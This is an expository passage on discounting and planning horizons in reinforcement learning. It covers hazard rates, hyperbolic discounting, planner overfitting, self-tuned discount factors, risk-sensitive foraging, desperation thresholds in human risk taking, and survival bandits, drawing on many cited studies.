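The prediction that an agent should discount at about the hazard rate follows from a short calculation. Suppose that every episode has the same chance of ending at each step, whatever the agent does. Let e^(−λ) be the chance of surviving one step, so that a hazard rate of 2% corresponds to a λ of about 0.0202. The agent survives t steps with probability e^(−λt), and it collects the reward at step t only if it survives that long. If it does not discount at all, the total it can expect is

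E[r₀] + e^(−λ)E[r₁] + e^(−2λ)E[r₂] + … = Σ e^(−λt) E[rₜ]

where E[rₜ] is the average reward its policy would earn at step t if episodes never ended early. Replacing e^(−λ) with γ turns this into the discounted return of an agent in a completely safe environment. Fedus and colleagues, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, prove that the two values are equal for every policy, state and action, so the same policy is best for both agents. Lenders follow similar reasoning. According to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a creditor ought to charge interest in line with the risk that the debtor defaults.

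An agent can learn this discount without knowing the hazard. When a step ends the episode, the Q-learning target is the reward alone, because there is no next state. Suppose γ is 1, the present reward is 0 and the highest value estimate in the next state is 10. With a 2% hazard, the target is 10 in 98% of updates and 0 in the rest, so the estimate settles around 9.8. Like Wary's low expectations, this estimate would remain after the hazard was removed if training had stopped.

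A hazard and a discount rate are equivalent only on average. With a 2% hazard, a reward of 2 that is 30 steps away is a gamble with a 55% chance of paying out. For a safe agent with a γ of 0.98, the same reward is certain but discounted to 1.09. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two. An agent with square-root utility would value the gamble at about 0.6, so it would take an immediate 1 in the hazardous environment and wait in the safe one. A hazard can therefore make a risk-averse agent look much less patient than we would expect from the hazard rate alone.

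### A discount factor and a hazard multiply

Designers often set γ below 1 in environments where episodes can also end early, so the agent discounts future rewards for both reasons. With a γ of 0.99 and a 2% chance of termination at each step, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.970, and the planning horizon falls from 100 steps to about 34.

Combining a termination hazard with a discount factor can reverse a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in 30 steps. The delayed reward is worth 1.48 with a γ of 0.99 and no hazard, and 1.09 with a γ of 1 and a 2% hazard per step, so the agent waits in both cases. With a γ of 0.99 and a 2% hazard, it is worth 0.81, and the agent takes the 1. At a γ of 0.99, the switch comes at a hazard of about 1.3% per step. A developer who copies a standard γ of 0.99 into an environment where runs often end early may therefore get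 a far less patient agent than intended.

### Random episode lengths

Episode lengths can also be random without a constant hazard. For example, a website's operator can't know how long a particular visitor will stay, but can learn the distribution of visit lengths. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for any distribution of episode lengths, an agent should weight the reward at step h by P(H ≥ h), the probability that the episode's length H is at least h steps.

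Suppose that a third of episodes last 10 steps, a third last 20 and a third last 30. A reward at step 5 counts in full, one at step 15 counts for two thirds and one at step 25 counts for a third. A planner that treated every episode as lasting the average 20 steps would overvalue the reward at step 15 and ignore the one at step 25. Mandal and colleagues warn that using the average fails when a few episodes are extremely long. Their algorithm instead plans backwards from a distant cut-off and discounts each step by the chance that an episode that has lasted this long will continue. It also works when the agent has to estimate the distribution of episode lengths as it learns.

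In this example, the best policy depends on how many steps have passed. An agent at step 9 will probably have at least 10 more steps, while an agent at step 29 has only one left. With a constant hazard, the agent can ignore the step count, because an episode that has lasted 500 steps is as likely to end at the next step as one that has just started.

### Why an uncertain hazard favours the distant future

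Suppose instead that the hazard is constant within each episode but differs between episodes, and the agent can't observe it. Peter Sozou analysed this case in a 1998 article on animal and human discounting. He started with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of λ. If the prior is exponential with mean k, small hazards are the most likely and large ones are increasingly rare. The chance of surviving to time t is then the average of e^(−λt) over the prior:

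S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ

Both exponentials contain λ, so they combine into e^(−λ(1/k + t)). The integral of that expression over all λ from zero upwards is 1/(1/k + t), which leaves

S(t) = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Here, an agent with no preference for early rewards produces the hyperbolic curve that psychologists fit to people's choices.

As in the toy environment, uncertainty about the hazard makes waiting more worthwhile if the average hazard stays the same. Suppose half of episodes have no hazard and half have a hazard of 4% per step. After 30 steps, all of the safe episodes and 29% of the dangerous ones are still running, which is about 65% overall. If every episode had a hazard of 2% per step, 55% would still be running. The difference grows with time because nearly all long episodes are safe ones.

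The table compares four distributions with the same average λ of 0.02.

| How λ varies between episodes | Still running after 30 steps | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.02 | 55% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Anything from 0 to 0.04, equally likely | 58% | 25% | 8% |
| Exponential prior | 63% | 33% | 14% |
| Either 0 or 0.04, equally likely | 65% | 51% | 50% |

Tannira and Bettencourt give a general formula that covers the first and third rows. It uses the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. If λ follows a gamma distribution with mean m and shape n, the survival curve is (1 + mt/n)^(−n). A shape of 1 gives Sozou's hyperbola. As n increases, the distribution narrows around its mean and the survival curve approaches the ordinary exponential.

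The result depends on which average the designer holds constant. Suppose every episode has a hazard of 2% per step, so that episodes last 50 steps on average. The designer then gives half of the episodes a hazard of 1.25% and the other half 5%, for average lengths of 80 and 20 steps. The overall average length is still 50 steps, but the average hazard has risen to about 3.1%. Only 45% of episodes now survive 30 steps, compared with 55% before, although slightly more survive 100 steps. This change would make an agent less patient about most rewards that are worth waiting for. Experimenters studying uncertain hazard therefore have to report which average they kept fixed.

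### Survivors should become more patient

An agent that has survived for a while has evidence that its episode is safe. In the even mix of 0% and 4% hazards, 77% of the episodes still running after 30 steps are safe. The expected hazard for a survivor is therefore about 0.9% per step, less than half the original 2%.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the general rule for a gamma prior. An agent that has survived to time t should expect a hazard of

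α₀ / (β₀ + t)

where α₀ is the shape of the prior and α₀/β₀ is its mean. For an exponential prior with a mean of 0.02, α₀ is 1 and β₀ is 50, so the expected hazard halves after 50 steps and halves again after 150.

An agent with this prior and a γ of 0.99 might be offered a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in 30 steps, and get the same offer again later. At the start, the delayed reward is worth 0.92, so the agent takes the immediate one. After surviving 13 steps, it should prefer to wait, and after 100 steps the delayed reward is worth 1.23.

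Schultheis and colleagues found the same pattern in two simulations. In one, an agent earned a steady income and could spend it for immediate reward or invest it for later interest. It spent at first, then switched to investing once it had survived long enough. In the other, a point on a line started between a small nearby reward and a large distant one. It moved to the small reward, stayed for a while, then moved to the large one. With exponential discounting, the values did not change over time and neither switch occurred.

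Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings. Sozou's theory explains why someone might demand a reward of 1 today rather than 2 in 30 days, yet prefer 2 in 130 days to 1 in 100. It does not explain why that person would switch to the smaller reward when day 100 arrived. If nothing has gone wrong by then, they have more reason to wait than they did at the start. Many people associate hyperbolic discounting with the opposite change, in which someone resolves to save for Christmas but spends the money on a summer holiday.

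Dasgupta and Maskin explain the Christmas lapse by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Blackberries are more nourishing but usually ripen later, though either crop might ripen early. At first, the chance of early blackberries makes the longer wait attractive. As days pass and neither crop ripens, the chance of an early harvest falls for both. The bird loses more from this at the blackberry bush, because blackberries are worth more, so it may eventually switch to the raspberries. Uncertain timing can therefore make an agent less patient as it waits, which is the opposite of the effect of an uncertain hazard.

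The firmer a survivor's prior, the more slowly it should become patient. With an α₀ of 20 and a β₀ of 1,000, the expected hazard again starts at 2%, but takes 1,000 steps to halve instead of 50. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* uses this idea to model how animals explore a strange object that might expose them to a predator. "Brave" animals have a flexible prior with a low average hazard. They make longer and longer visits, and after ten safe visits their estimate of the hazard is close to zero. "Timid" animals have a firmer prior with a higher average. They keep their visits short, and their estimate barely changes over ten visits. If an artificial agent learned a firm expectation of danger during training, a few safe episodes after training might likewise do little to make it more patient.

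### Agents that discount hyperbolically

Standard algorithms such as Q-learning rely on a constant γ, so they can't learn hyperbolic values directly. In 2019, Fedus and colleagues built an agent that learns several value estimates at once, each with a different γ, and acts on a weighted sum of them. This works because averaging γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1 gives 1/(1 + t), which is a hyperbola.

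They tested the method in Pathworld, the environment where path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i. Each test episode had its own hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. On average, path i is then worth i/(1 + 0.05i²), and the fourth and fifth paths are equally good, at 2.22. The hyperbolic agent estimated these values with a mean squared error of 0.002. For agents with a single γ, the error ranged from 0.566 to 2.809.

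These errors matter less if the agent only has to choose the best path. An agent with a γ of 0.975 still chooses correctly, even though it values the fourth path at 2.67. It would make mistakes if it had to compare paths of very different lengths. For example, it would value a reward of 10 after 100 steps at 0.80, when the true average is 1.67.

The hyperbolic agent also had the advantage of knowing the true hazard distribution. When Fedus and colleagues gave it an average hazard twice as high as the real one, its error rose to 0.493. With half the real average, its error rose to 0.814, which was worse than the best single-γ agent. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution but the hyperbolic agent assumed an exponential one, its error was 0.235, against 0.266 for a γ of 0.975 and 4.029 for a γ of 0.99. Hyperbolic discounting is a sensible default when the hazard is uncertain, but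 a well-chosen γ can perform nearly as well.

The next test used Atari video games, a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. Fedus and colleagues added their method to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to Q-learning, and its scores improved in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built another version that learned the same range of value estimates but chose its actions using a single γ, and it did nearly as well. Using hyperbolic discounting to choose actions made no significant difference. The benefit came from learning over several horizons at once, which seems to help a neural network build a better internal representation of the game.

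One possible reason is that the agent did not take account of having survived so far. Schultheis and colleagues criticised the method because the agent's policy doesn't change with time. At every step, the agent applies the discount curve as though the episode had just begun, so it never becomes more patient. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) corrected this by adjusting the weights as time passes. With a k of 1, the corrected agent multiplies value by 1/2 for the first step of delay and by 10/11 for the tenth. An agent with Sozou's prior would calculate the same chances of surviving those steps. The corrected agent did better than the original in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median gain of 18%.

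Moghimi and colleagues also tested an agent that could see how much time had passed but still restarted its discounting at every step. The corrected agent still performed considerably better, so knowing the time does not by itself explain the gain. Both agents discounted hyperbolically, so comparing them does not show that hyperbolic discounting beats a well-chosen γ. Each agent also had only three training runs per game, so chance could have strongly affected the results in individual games.

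In a simpler environment, Moghimi and colleagues calculated how the shape of the discount curve interacts with attitude to risk. An agent on a grid chose between six exits at increasing distances, most of which offered a gamble. They compared a γ of 0.8 with a hyperbolic curve that fell more steeply at first and less steeply later. Under the hyperbolic curve, a risk-neutral agent switched from the second exit to the first, which offered a gamble sooner. A moderately risk-averse agent switched from the third exit to the fifth, and a strongly risk-averse one from the fourth to the sixth, which was far away but nearly safe. The same change in discounting can make an agent look more or less patient, depending on its attitude to risk.

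An agent can also learn how much weight to give each horizon. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* first measured which fixed γ worked best in a grid where an agent had to collect 40 rewards from two clusters. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards lay close together and about 32 when they were more scattered. Having fewer rewards also favoured longer horizons. This kind of scarcity calls for more patience because the agent has to look further ahead to find rewards. An agent that learned its own weights then adapted well to a sequence of three tasks, although in the last task five of its ten runs favoured unsuitable horizons.

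### When the agent can change the hazard

A hazard stops being equivalent to a discount rate when the agent's actions affect the hazard. Suppose an agent that does not discount can earn 1.2 per step with a 5% chance of termination at each step, or 1 per step with a 1% chance. If it collects each reward before the risk of termination applies, it earns 24 on average from the riskier option and 100 from the safer one, so it should choose the safer one. With no risk of termination, an agent would choose 1.2 over 1 at any γ. Avoidable danger can therefore make an agent act far-sightedly by giving up immediate reward to protect its future.

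*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses agents whose chance of continuing falls when they violate a constraint. Adding the same amount to every reward affects these agents' best policy, because the extra reward makes continuing more valuable. It would not affect the best policy of an ordinary discounting agent in a task that never ends. A budget that the agent can exhaust creates the same kind of termination risk.

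## How noise and scarce data shorten the best planning horizon

An agent can have good reason to plan less far ahead even when nothing threatens to end the episode, because it usually has to estimate how the environment works from a limited number of tries. Suppose it can take a reward of 6 now or follow one of ten long routes, each of which pays 5 on average. Its estimates of the routes' values have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking route will typically seem worth about 8.1, so the agent gives up the 6 for a route that pays 5 on average.

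In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call this problem planner overfitting. A planner that searches for the best plan tends to find one whose value it has overestimated. Discounting more heavily than the true objective requires is a crude protection against this. If each route takes ten steps and the agent plans with a γ of 0.95, the 8.1 shrinks to 4.8 and the agent takes the 6. But the agent would also turn down a route that was really worth 9, because it would value that route at 5.4. With sixteen times as much data, the errors would have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the best-looking route would seem to be worth about 5.8, and the agent would choose correctly without extra discounting.

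### A bound on the loss

In 2015, Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with an imperfect model. The agent estimates the transitions from data and plans with a discount factor γ′, which may be lower than the true γ. It then acts in the real environment, where the true γ determines how well it has done. For rewards between 0 and R, Arumugam and colleagues give the bound as

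loss ≤ R(γ − γ′) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) + 2RL / (1 − γ′)²

L = √( log(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. N is the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transitions, given the rewards and γ′.

In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) call the first term bias and the second variance. Bias is the loss from planning for the wrong objective, and it disappears when γ′ equals γ. Variance is the loss from model errors. It grows with the horizon because these errors accumulate along a plan.

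Suppose the true γ is 0.99 and rewards go up to 1. If h is the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ′), the bound simplifies to

100 − h + 2h²L

At a horizon of h steps, planning one step further reduces the bias by 1 and increases the variance by about 4hL. The two changes are equal when h is 1/(4L), so an L of 0.01 gives a best horizon of 25 steps. L is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so sixteen times the data reduces L to 0.0025 and lengthens the best horizon to 100 steps, the same as in the true objective.

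| Planning horizon | Bound when L is 0.01 | Bound when L is 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 92 | 90.5 |
| 25 steps | 87.5 | 78.1 |
| 50 steps | 100 | 62.5 |
| 100 steps | 200 | 50 |

This simplification holds L fixed as the horizon changes, although N grows with γ′. When γ′ is 0, the only policy that can be optimal is taking the highest immediate reward everywhere. When γ′ is close to 1, N can be as large as the number of possible policies. Arumugam and colleagues estimated N in random environments with ten states and two actions, and found that it grew gradually. Their fitted curve gives about 19 policies for a γ′ of 0.96 and 20 for 0.99, out of 1,024 possible policies. Since L depends only on the logarithm of N, it hardly changes over that range. Khetarpal and colleagues also multiply the variance by γ′, which lengthens the best horizon in the example by half a step.

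The bound is extremely pessimistic. In an environment of this size, with a δ of 5%, reducing L to 0.01 takes about 48,000 tries of every action in every state. Even then, the lowest bound is 87.5, although no agent could lose more than 100. Yet when Arumugam and colleagues simulated such environments, an intermediate γ′ worked best with just 5 to 50 runs of ten steps each, and the best γ′ rose with the amount of data. The bound correctly predicts the direction of the effect but is a poor way to choose a horizon.

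Early termination also makes data about the later parts of an episode scarce, because few episodes last that long. A hazard can thus shorten the best planning horizon both because the episode may end before the agent can collect later rewards and because the agent has little data about them.

### Noise in transitions and noise in rewards

The bound depends on the number of tries but not on how noisy the environment is, although noise affects how much the agent learns from each try. If an action always leads to the same state, the agent can learn which state that is from one try. If the action leads to either of two states with equal odds, the agent's estimate of those odds will typically still be off by 10 percentage points after 25 tries. For a given amount of data, noise in transitions therefore makes the agent's model less accurate, which favours a shorter planning horizon.

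Noisy transitions can also change the best policy for an agent that has nothing left to learn. Suppose its discount factor γ is 0.9 and it can take a reward of 7 now or walk two steps to a reward of 10, which is worth 8.1 after discounting. If half of its attempts to move fail and it has to try again, the distant reward is worth only 6.7 on average, and the agent should take the 7.

Adding random noise that averages zero to rewards leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, so the best policy for a risk-neutral agent stays the same. The noise only slows learning. In the toy environment, the agent could take a sure 6 or wait for a reward that was equally likely to be 0 or 20. After four tries at waiting, there is a 31% chance that its average so far is 5 or less, which would make it wrongly prefer the 6. After sixteen tries, the chance of this mistake is 4%. If the reward for waiting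 averaged only 4, noise could cause the opposite mistake, sometimes making the agent wait when it should take the 6.

### Low γ as regularisation

Regularisation means deliberately restricting a learner so that it does not fit accidents in a small sample. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what restriction a low discount factor imposes. They studied temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. Learning with a γ below the true value γₑ produces exactly the same estimates as learning with γₑ, provided one adjusts the scale of the rewards and the learning rate and adds a penalty of λV² for each value estimate V, where

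λ = (γₑ − γ) / 2γ

Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a penalty weight λ of 0.05. Because the penalty grows with the square of the estimate, it mainly lowers very high estimates, including those from a few lucky samples.

Amit and colleagues first tested the effect on 1,000 random four-by-four grids. With little data, a lower γ produced more accurate value estimates, even though they measured accuracy against the true values for a γ of 0.99. The lower γ helped most when the data covered all states evenly. It also helped more when the agent moved around the environment slowly, so that a short run gave an unrepresentative sample. They then trained simulated robots for 200,000 steps or fewer and scored them without discounting. A γ of around 0.99 was best at 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps, though results varied widely between robots.

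Reducing the discount factor γ corrects for scarce data, but by the same proportion for every action. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that it has the same effect as adding imaginary data in which every state is equally likely to come next. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 adds one imaginary transition for every ten real ones. An action that the agent has tried 1,000 times gets 100 imaginary transitions, and one it has tried ten times gets only one, although the second estimate needs more correction. When the data are uneven, a separate correction for each action should work better. In the paper's grid experiments, an ordinary penalty on the size of the learner's parameters did about as well as a low γ. A designer can therefore protect an agent against scarce data without making it discount the future so heavily.

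Recent systems that plan with a learned model face the same trade-off in how many steps they look ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only this number and kept the trained model fixed. The best setting was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. When the system looked 20 steps ahead, its scores on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at its normal setting, because prediction errors had compounded.

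If lack of knowledge shortens the best horizon, experience should lengthen it. Khetarpal and colleagues tested this with meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it learns faster in new ones. Their agent faced fifteen similar tasks, each with ten states and two actions. It combined five samples of each action in each state with what it had learned from earlier tasks. The best γ for planning rose from below 0.5 in early tasks to above 0.7 in later ones, when the true γ was 0.99. When the tasks had little in common, the best γ stayed at about 0.5. Training environments that differ greatly from one another may therefore keep the best horizon short, even after the agent has seen many of them.

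### When impatience pays

Discounting too heavily can also help an agent whose beliefs about the environment stay wrong. Burk and Averbeck compared patient and impatient agents in three tasks. In the first, the agents chose between a reward now and a larger, less certain one later. In the second, they guessed the main colour of the beads in an urn, and could first draw up to 20 beads, losing 0.10 for each. A correct guess earned 10 and a wrong one lost 12. In the third, they repeatedly chose among three options that gave a reward 80%, 50% or 30% of the time, and a new option occasionally replaced one of them.

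| Task | γ of the two agents | What both agents expect | Patient agent earns more | Impatient agent earns more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward now or later | 0.99 and 0.6 | Each step towards the later reward succeeds 55% of the time in one test, 99% in the other | Expected 55%, actual 99% | Expected 99%, actual 55% |
| Urn of beads | 0.99 and 0.55 | 55% of beads have the main colour | Actual 75% | Actual 54% |
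| Changing options | 0.99 and 0.65 | An 8% chance of a replacement per trial | Actual below about 6% | Actual above about 14% |

In each task, the impatient agent did better when the future was less dependable than the agents expected. A small difference was enough in the urn task, where a 54% majority meant that each bead carried slightly less information than expected. The patient agent kept drawing, and the extra beads cost more than it gained from better guesses. In the third task, the patient agent spent many trials on new options that disappeared before it could benefit from what it had learned. When the replacement rate was the expected 8%, the two agents earned the same.

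An agent that maximises its total reward and has correct beliefs can't be beaten, on average, by one that maximises something else. Impatience can therefore help only by offsetting a mistake. Suppose an agent can have 40 now or 500 after five steps that must all succeed, each with a 55% chance. The later reward is worth about 25 on average. An agent with a γ of 0.99 that expects each step to succeed 99% of the time values it at 452 and waits. An agent with the same mistaken belief but a γ of 0.6 values it at 37 and takes the 40. An agent with a γ of 0.99 that knows the true odds values it at 24 and also takes the 40. Correcting the belief works as well as impatience, and the corrected agent would still wait when waiting was worthwhile.

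Impatience therefore helps only if the agent is over-optimistic. An agent trained in a reliable simulator and then used somewhere less reliable may well be. Harsh training tends to have the opposite effect, because agents learn to expect little from the future. If such an agent is too pessimistic for the environment where it is used, a low γ makes its mistake worse.

The impatient agent also chose new options less often than the patient one at every replacement rate. Impatience here made the agent stay with options it knew, contrary to the popular prediction that impatience goes with risk-taking.

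### Do agents shorten their own horizons?

Noise and scarce data change which γ works best, but an agent's γ stays fixed unless its designer or an algorithm adjusts it. In *Meta-learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Schweighofer and Doya (2003) described an early algorithm that tunes γ and other settings by making small random changes and moving each setting in directions that increase reward. It found suitable values in a button-pressing task and a control task. Schweighofer and Doya also argued that γ should not be too high where transitions are highly random or change over time, because long-term predictions are then unreliable. This is a reason to expect self-tuning agents to shorten their horizons under noise, but the algorithm's success in finding good settings does not show that they do.

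The closest thing to a direct test is a small demonstration in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018). The method updates the agent using the current γ, calculates from further experience how a slightly different γ would have changed the result, and adjusts γ accordingly. They applied it to a chain of ten steps that alternated between a reliable reward of 0.1 and noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The reliable rewards add up to 0.5, while the total noise has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The method learned a high γ for the states with reliable rewards and a low one for the noisy states. So zero-mean noise in rewards can lower the γ that is best for learning, even though it does not change the best policy. However, the agent only predicted rewards and made no choices, so the result does not show that noise made its behaviour impatient.

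Xu and colleagues also tested agents on 57 Atari games. With a fixed γ of 0.99, the median score was 144% of a human player's. It rose to 212% at 0.995 and fell to 115% at 0.999, so planning too far ahead also hurt performance. An agent that tuned its own γ reached 268%. It could lower γ when that helped learning, but the designers still chose the fixed reference γ, here 0.995, that determined how much later rewards counted when judging whether each adjustment was an improvement.

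*Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) finds that when conditions change quickly, self-tuning gives small or inconsistent gains over fixed settings unless the tuning algorithm receives information about the context. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, instead used evolution to set γ, the learning rate and the amount of exploration, together with extra rewards that guide learning. They aimed to make learning more effective, and their work shows that selection can tune γ but not whether noise would raise or lower it.

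Some harder conditions call for longer horizons instead. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* found this both when rewards were scattered and when a large, distant reward disappeared after a time limit. In the second case, the agent had to fetch the distant reward before collecting smaller ones nearby, and a horizon of 128 steps worked best. A self-tuning agent that responded correctly to these conditions would lengthen its horizon.

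### Horizons in people with unpredictable childhoods

People may also plan less far ahead when they are unsure how their surroundings work, and an unpredictable childhood may strengthen that response. Chen, Harhen and colleagues (2024), in *Early-life unpredictability modulates planning horizon in a structured foraging task*, had 297 adults dig for treasure on simulated planets. Each dig on a planet tended to yield less than the last, and yields fell faster on some types of planet than on others. Participants had to decide when to leave for another planet. Someone who discounts the future heavily stays too long, because the rewards from leaving come later.

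Chen and colleagues fitted an adaptive discounting model to these choices. In the model, a person's discount factor falls as they become less certain which type of planet they are on. Three parameters set the person's basic level of discounting, how strongly uncertainty increases it, and how readily they assume that there are new types of planet. Of the participants, 263 also completed a questionnaire about unpredictability before age 18.

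People with less predictable childhoods tended to respond more strongly to uncertainty, but they did not have a higher basic level of discounting. The correlation was very weak, with a Kendall's τ of 0.084. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of participants, the one with the less predictable childhood would have the stronger response about 54% of the time. The p-value was 0.048, which would not be significant after correcting for the three parameters tested. Two of the questionnaire's five subscales, on parents' circumstances and the physical environment, had stronger correlations of about 0.16, which would still be significant after correcting for the five subscales. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress had no detectable effect.

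If the result holds up, childhood unpredictability makes people plan less far ahead only when they are uncertain. They would be responding to cues rather than being impatient in general. The effect may not be a change in discounting, since people would also stay too long on a planet if uncertainty made them expect less from the next one.

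## How scarcity and the threat of ruin change risk taking

Under the energy-budget rule, which Stephens derived in 1981, a forager should avoid variability when the safe option meets its needs and seek variability when it does not. Suppose a small bird in winter has time for one more meal before night. One feeding place always has three seeds, and another has either none or six, with equal odds. If three seeds are enough to last the night, the bird should take them, because it would starve half of the time at the other place. If it needs five, the gamble is its only chance of surviving.

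The bird doesn't have to like risk to follow this rule, and neither did the agent in the earlier example, whose episode ended unless it collected at least 10. A budget can create a similar threshold for an artificial agent.

### When a forager should gamble

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out Stephens's derivation. The bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird needs more than R to survive. Its chance of survival is

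1 − Φ(z), where z = (R − μ) / σ

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The bird should therefore make z as low as it can. If its average reserves exceed R, z is negative, and reducing the variability lowers it further. If they fall short of R, z is positive, and more variability brings it down towards zero.

Suppose a bird needs 100 units of energy to survive a mild night and 120 to survive a cold one. Two feeding places both leave it with 110 units on average, but the standard deviation is 10 at the steady place and 30 at the variable one. On a mild night, the bird has an 84% chance of surviving if it feeds at the steady place and 63% if it feeds at the variable one. On a cold night, the chances are 16% and 37%, so it should feed at the variable place. It should do so even if the variable place left it with only 105 units on average, because its chance of surviving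 the cold night would still be 31%.

The choice matters less the further the bird is from its threshold. If both places left it with 200 units on average, it would almost certainly survive the mild night wherever it fed. Lim and colleagues conclude that natural selection can favour a strong preference only near the threshold.

The clearest evidence for the rule comes from yellow-eyed juncos, which are small North American birds. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) describes an experiment in which Caraco and colleagues offered the birds a choice between three seeds and an even chance of none or six. The birds preferred the sure three at 19°C, when three seeds per trial were enough to maintain their weight, and the gamble at 1°C, when three were not enough.

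Most later experiments have not reproduced this switch. Lim and colleagues count only 10 studies that support the rule among 35 that manipulated animals' energy budgets. Bateson reports that two attempts with starlings failed. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable patches when the journey between patches was short, which made the environment rich, but were indifferent rather than risk-seeking when it was long.

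Lim and colleagues reply that many of the animals were probably too far from starvation for the choice to affect their survival, especially those of larger species, which can survive a bad day. This is plausible, but it makes the rule hard to refute, because an animal far from its threshold could then show any preference without contradicting it. A fair test would have to measure how much each choice changed the animal's chance of survival. Houston and Rosenström conclude in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (2023) that the field still has no simple general explanation that fits the evidence.

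The rule also fails to explain why animals treat variable delays differently from variable amounts. Bateson reports that they almost always prefer a variable delay to a fixed one with the same average. She suggests that they calculate the rate of food per unit of time for each visit and then average those rates, which gives extra weight to short delays. Ordinary discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 5.9 if it always arrives after five steps, but 6.7 on average if it is equally likely to arrive immediately or after ten. An impatient agent can therefore appear risk-seeking when it is risk-neutral about amounts, so a test of risk attitude should keep the timing fixed.

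The time left before the deadline matters too. A bird with low reserves at noon could starve before dusk, but it has hours to find more food. In some of the models Lim and colleagues review, such a bird should avoid risk at first and gamble only as dusk approaches. Houston and Rosenström likewise explain that reserves too small to last the night still have value while there is time to add to them.

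### A desperation threshold in people

Social scientists disagree about whether poverty makes people cautious or reckless. It may do both, as de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, argue. They suppose that each person has a desperation threshold, the level of resources that just covers their basic needs. People slightly above it have much to lose and should avoid risk. People below it have little left to lose and should take risks. The value of having resources x, measured from the threshold, is

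U(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), plus x/50 if x is above 0

The first term is an S-shaped curve, steep near the threshold and almost flat far below it. The second adds a small, steady benefit from extra resources once needs are met.

In a test of the model, people made hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a sure amount that rose from €100 to €700 in seven steps. If the threshold is sharp, someone who is €300 short of their needs should take a sure €300, although the gamble averages €400. Someone who is €600 short should refuse even a sure €500, because only the gamble can cover the shortfall.

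De Courson and colleagues surveyed 472 adults in France and the UK monthly for up to a year. They measured participants' resources in two ways. The objective measure was household income relative to unavoidable costs such as rent and energy. For the subjective measure, participants said how likely they were to become destitute or to lose their home or job.

| Survey answers from | Refused every gamble | Accepted at least five of the seven |
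|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.4% | 6% |
| Lowest 5% on the objective measure | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% on the subjective measure | 23.7% | 12% |

Extreme caution and extreme risk taking were both more common among the poorest, although the rise in risk taking was statistically reliable only for the subjective measure. Caution was still much more common than risk taking in both poor groups. A reader who saw only the averages would have concluded that poverty makes people cautious and missed the minority who took more risks.

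The model also predicts a V-shape, in which risk taking first falls and then rises as resources decline. De Courson and colleagues found this shape when they fitted two connected straight lines to the subjective measure, with the turning point among the lowest 4% of answers. But a smooth curve did not fit reliably better than a single straight line, and the rise among the poorest was not reliable on the objective measure. The survey therefore gives good evidence that poor people differ more from one another in their risk taking, but only weak evidence that a threshold is the reason.

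Laboratory games give more direct causal evidence. De Courson and colleagues cite several in which players needed a minimum number of points to be paid, and took more risks when they were below it. In *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, falling below a threshold led players to steal from one another, although they could lose only a small cash bonus. In the model, people below the threshold would stop gambling once their needs were secure, so their risk taking is not a lasting disposition.

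### What a budget does to an artificial agent

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse artificial agents under the same kind of pressure, using a model known as a survival bandit. In each round, the agent chooses between actions whose odds it knows. The reward R then changes its budget b:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + max(−bₜ₋₁, Rₜ)

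If a loss is larger than the agent's budget b, the budget falls to zero and the game ends. The agent receives a clipped reward of max(−b, R), where R is the reward before clipping, so an agent with a budget of 1 that loses 10 records a loss of only 1. This is limited liability, which also stops the shareholders of a bankrupt company from losing more than they invested.

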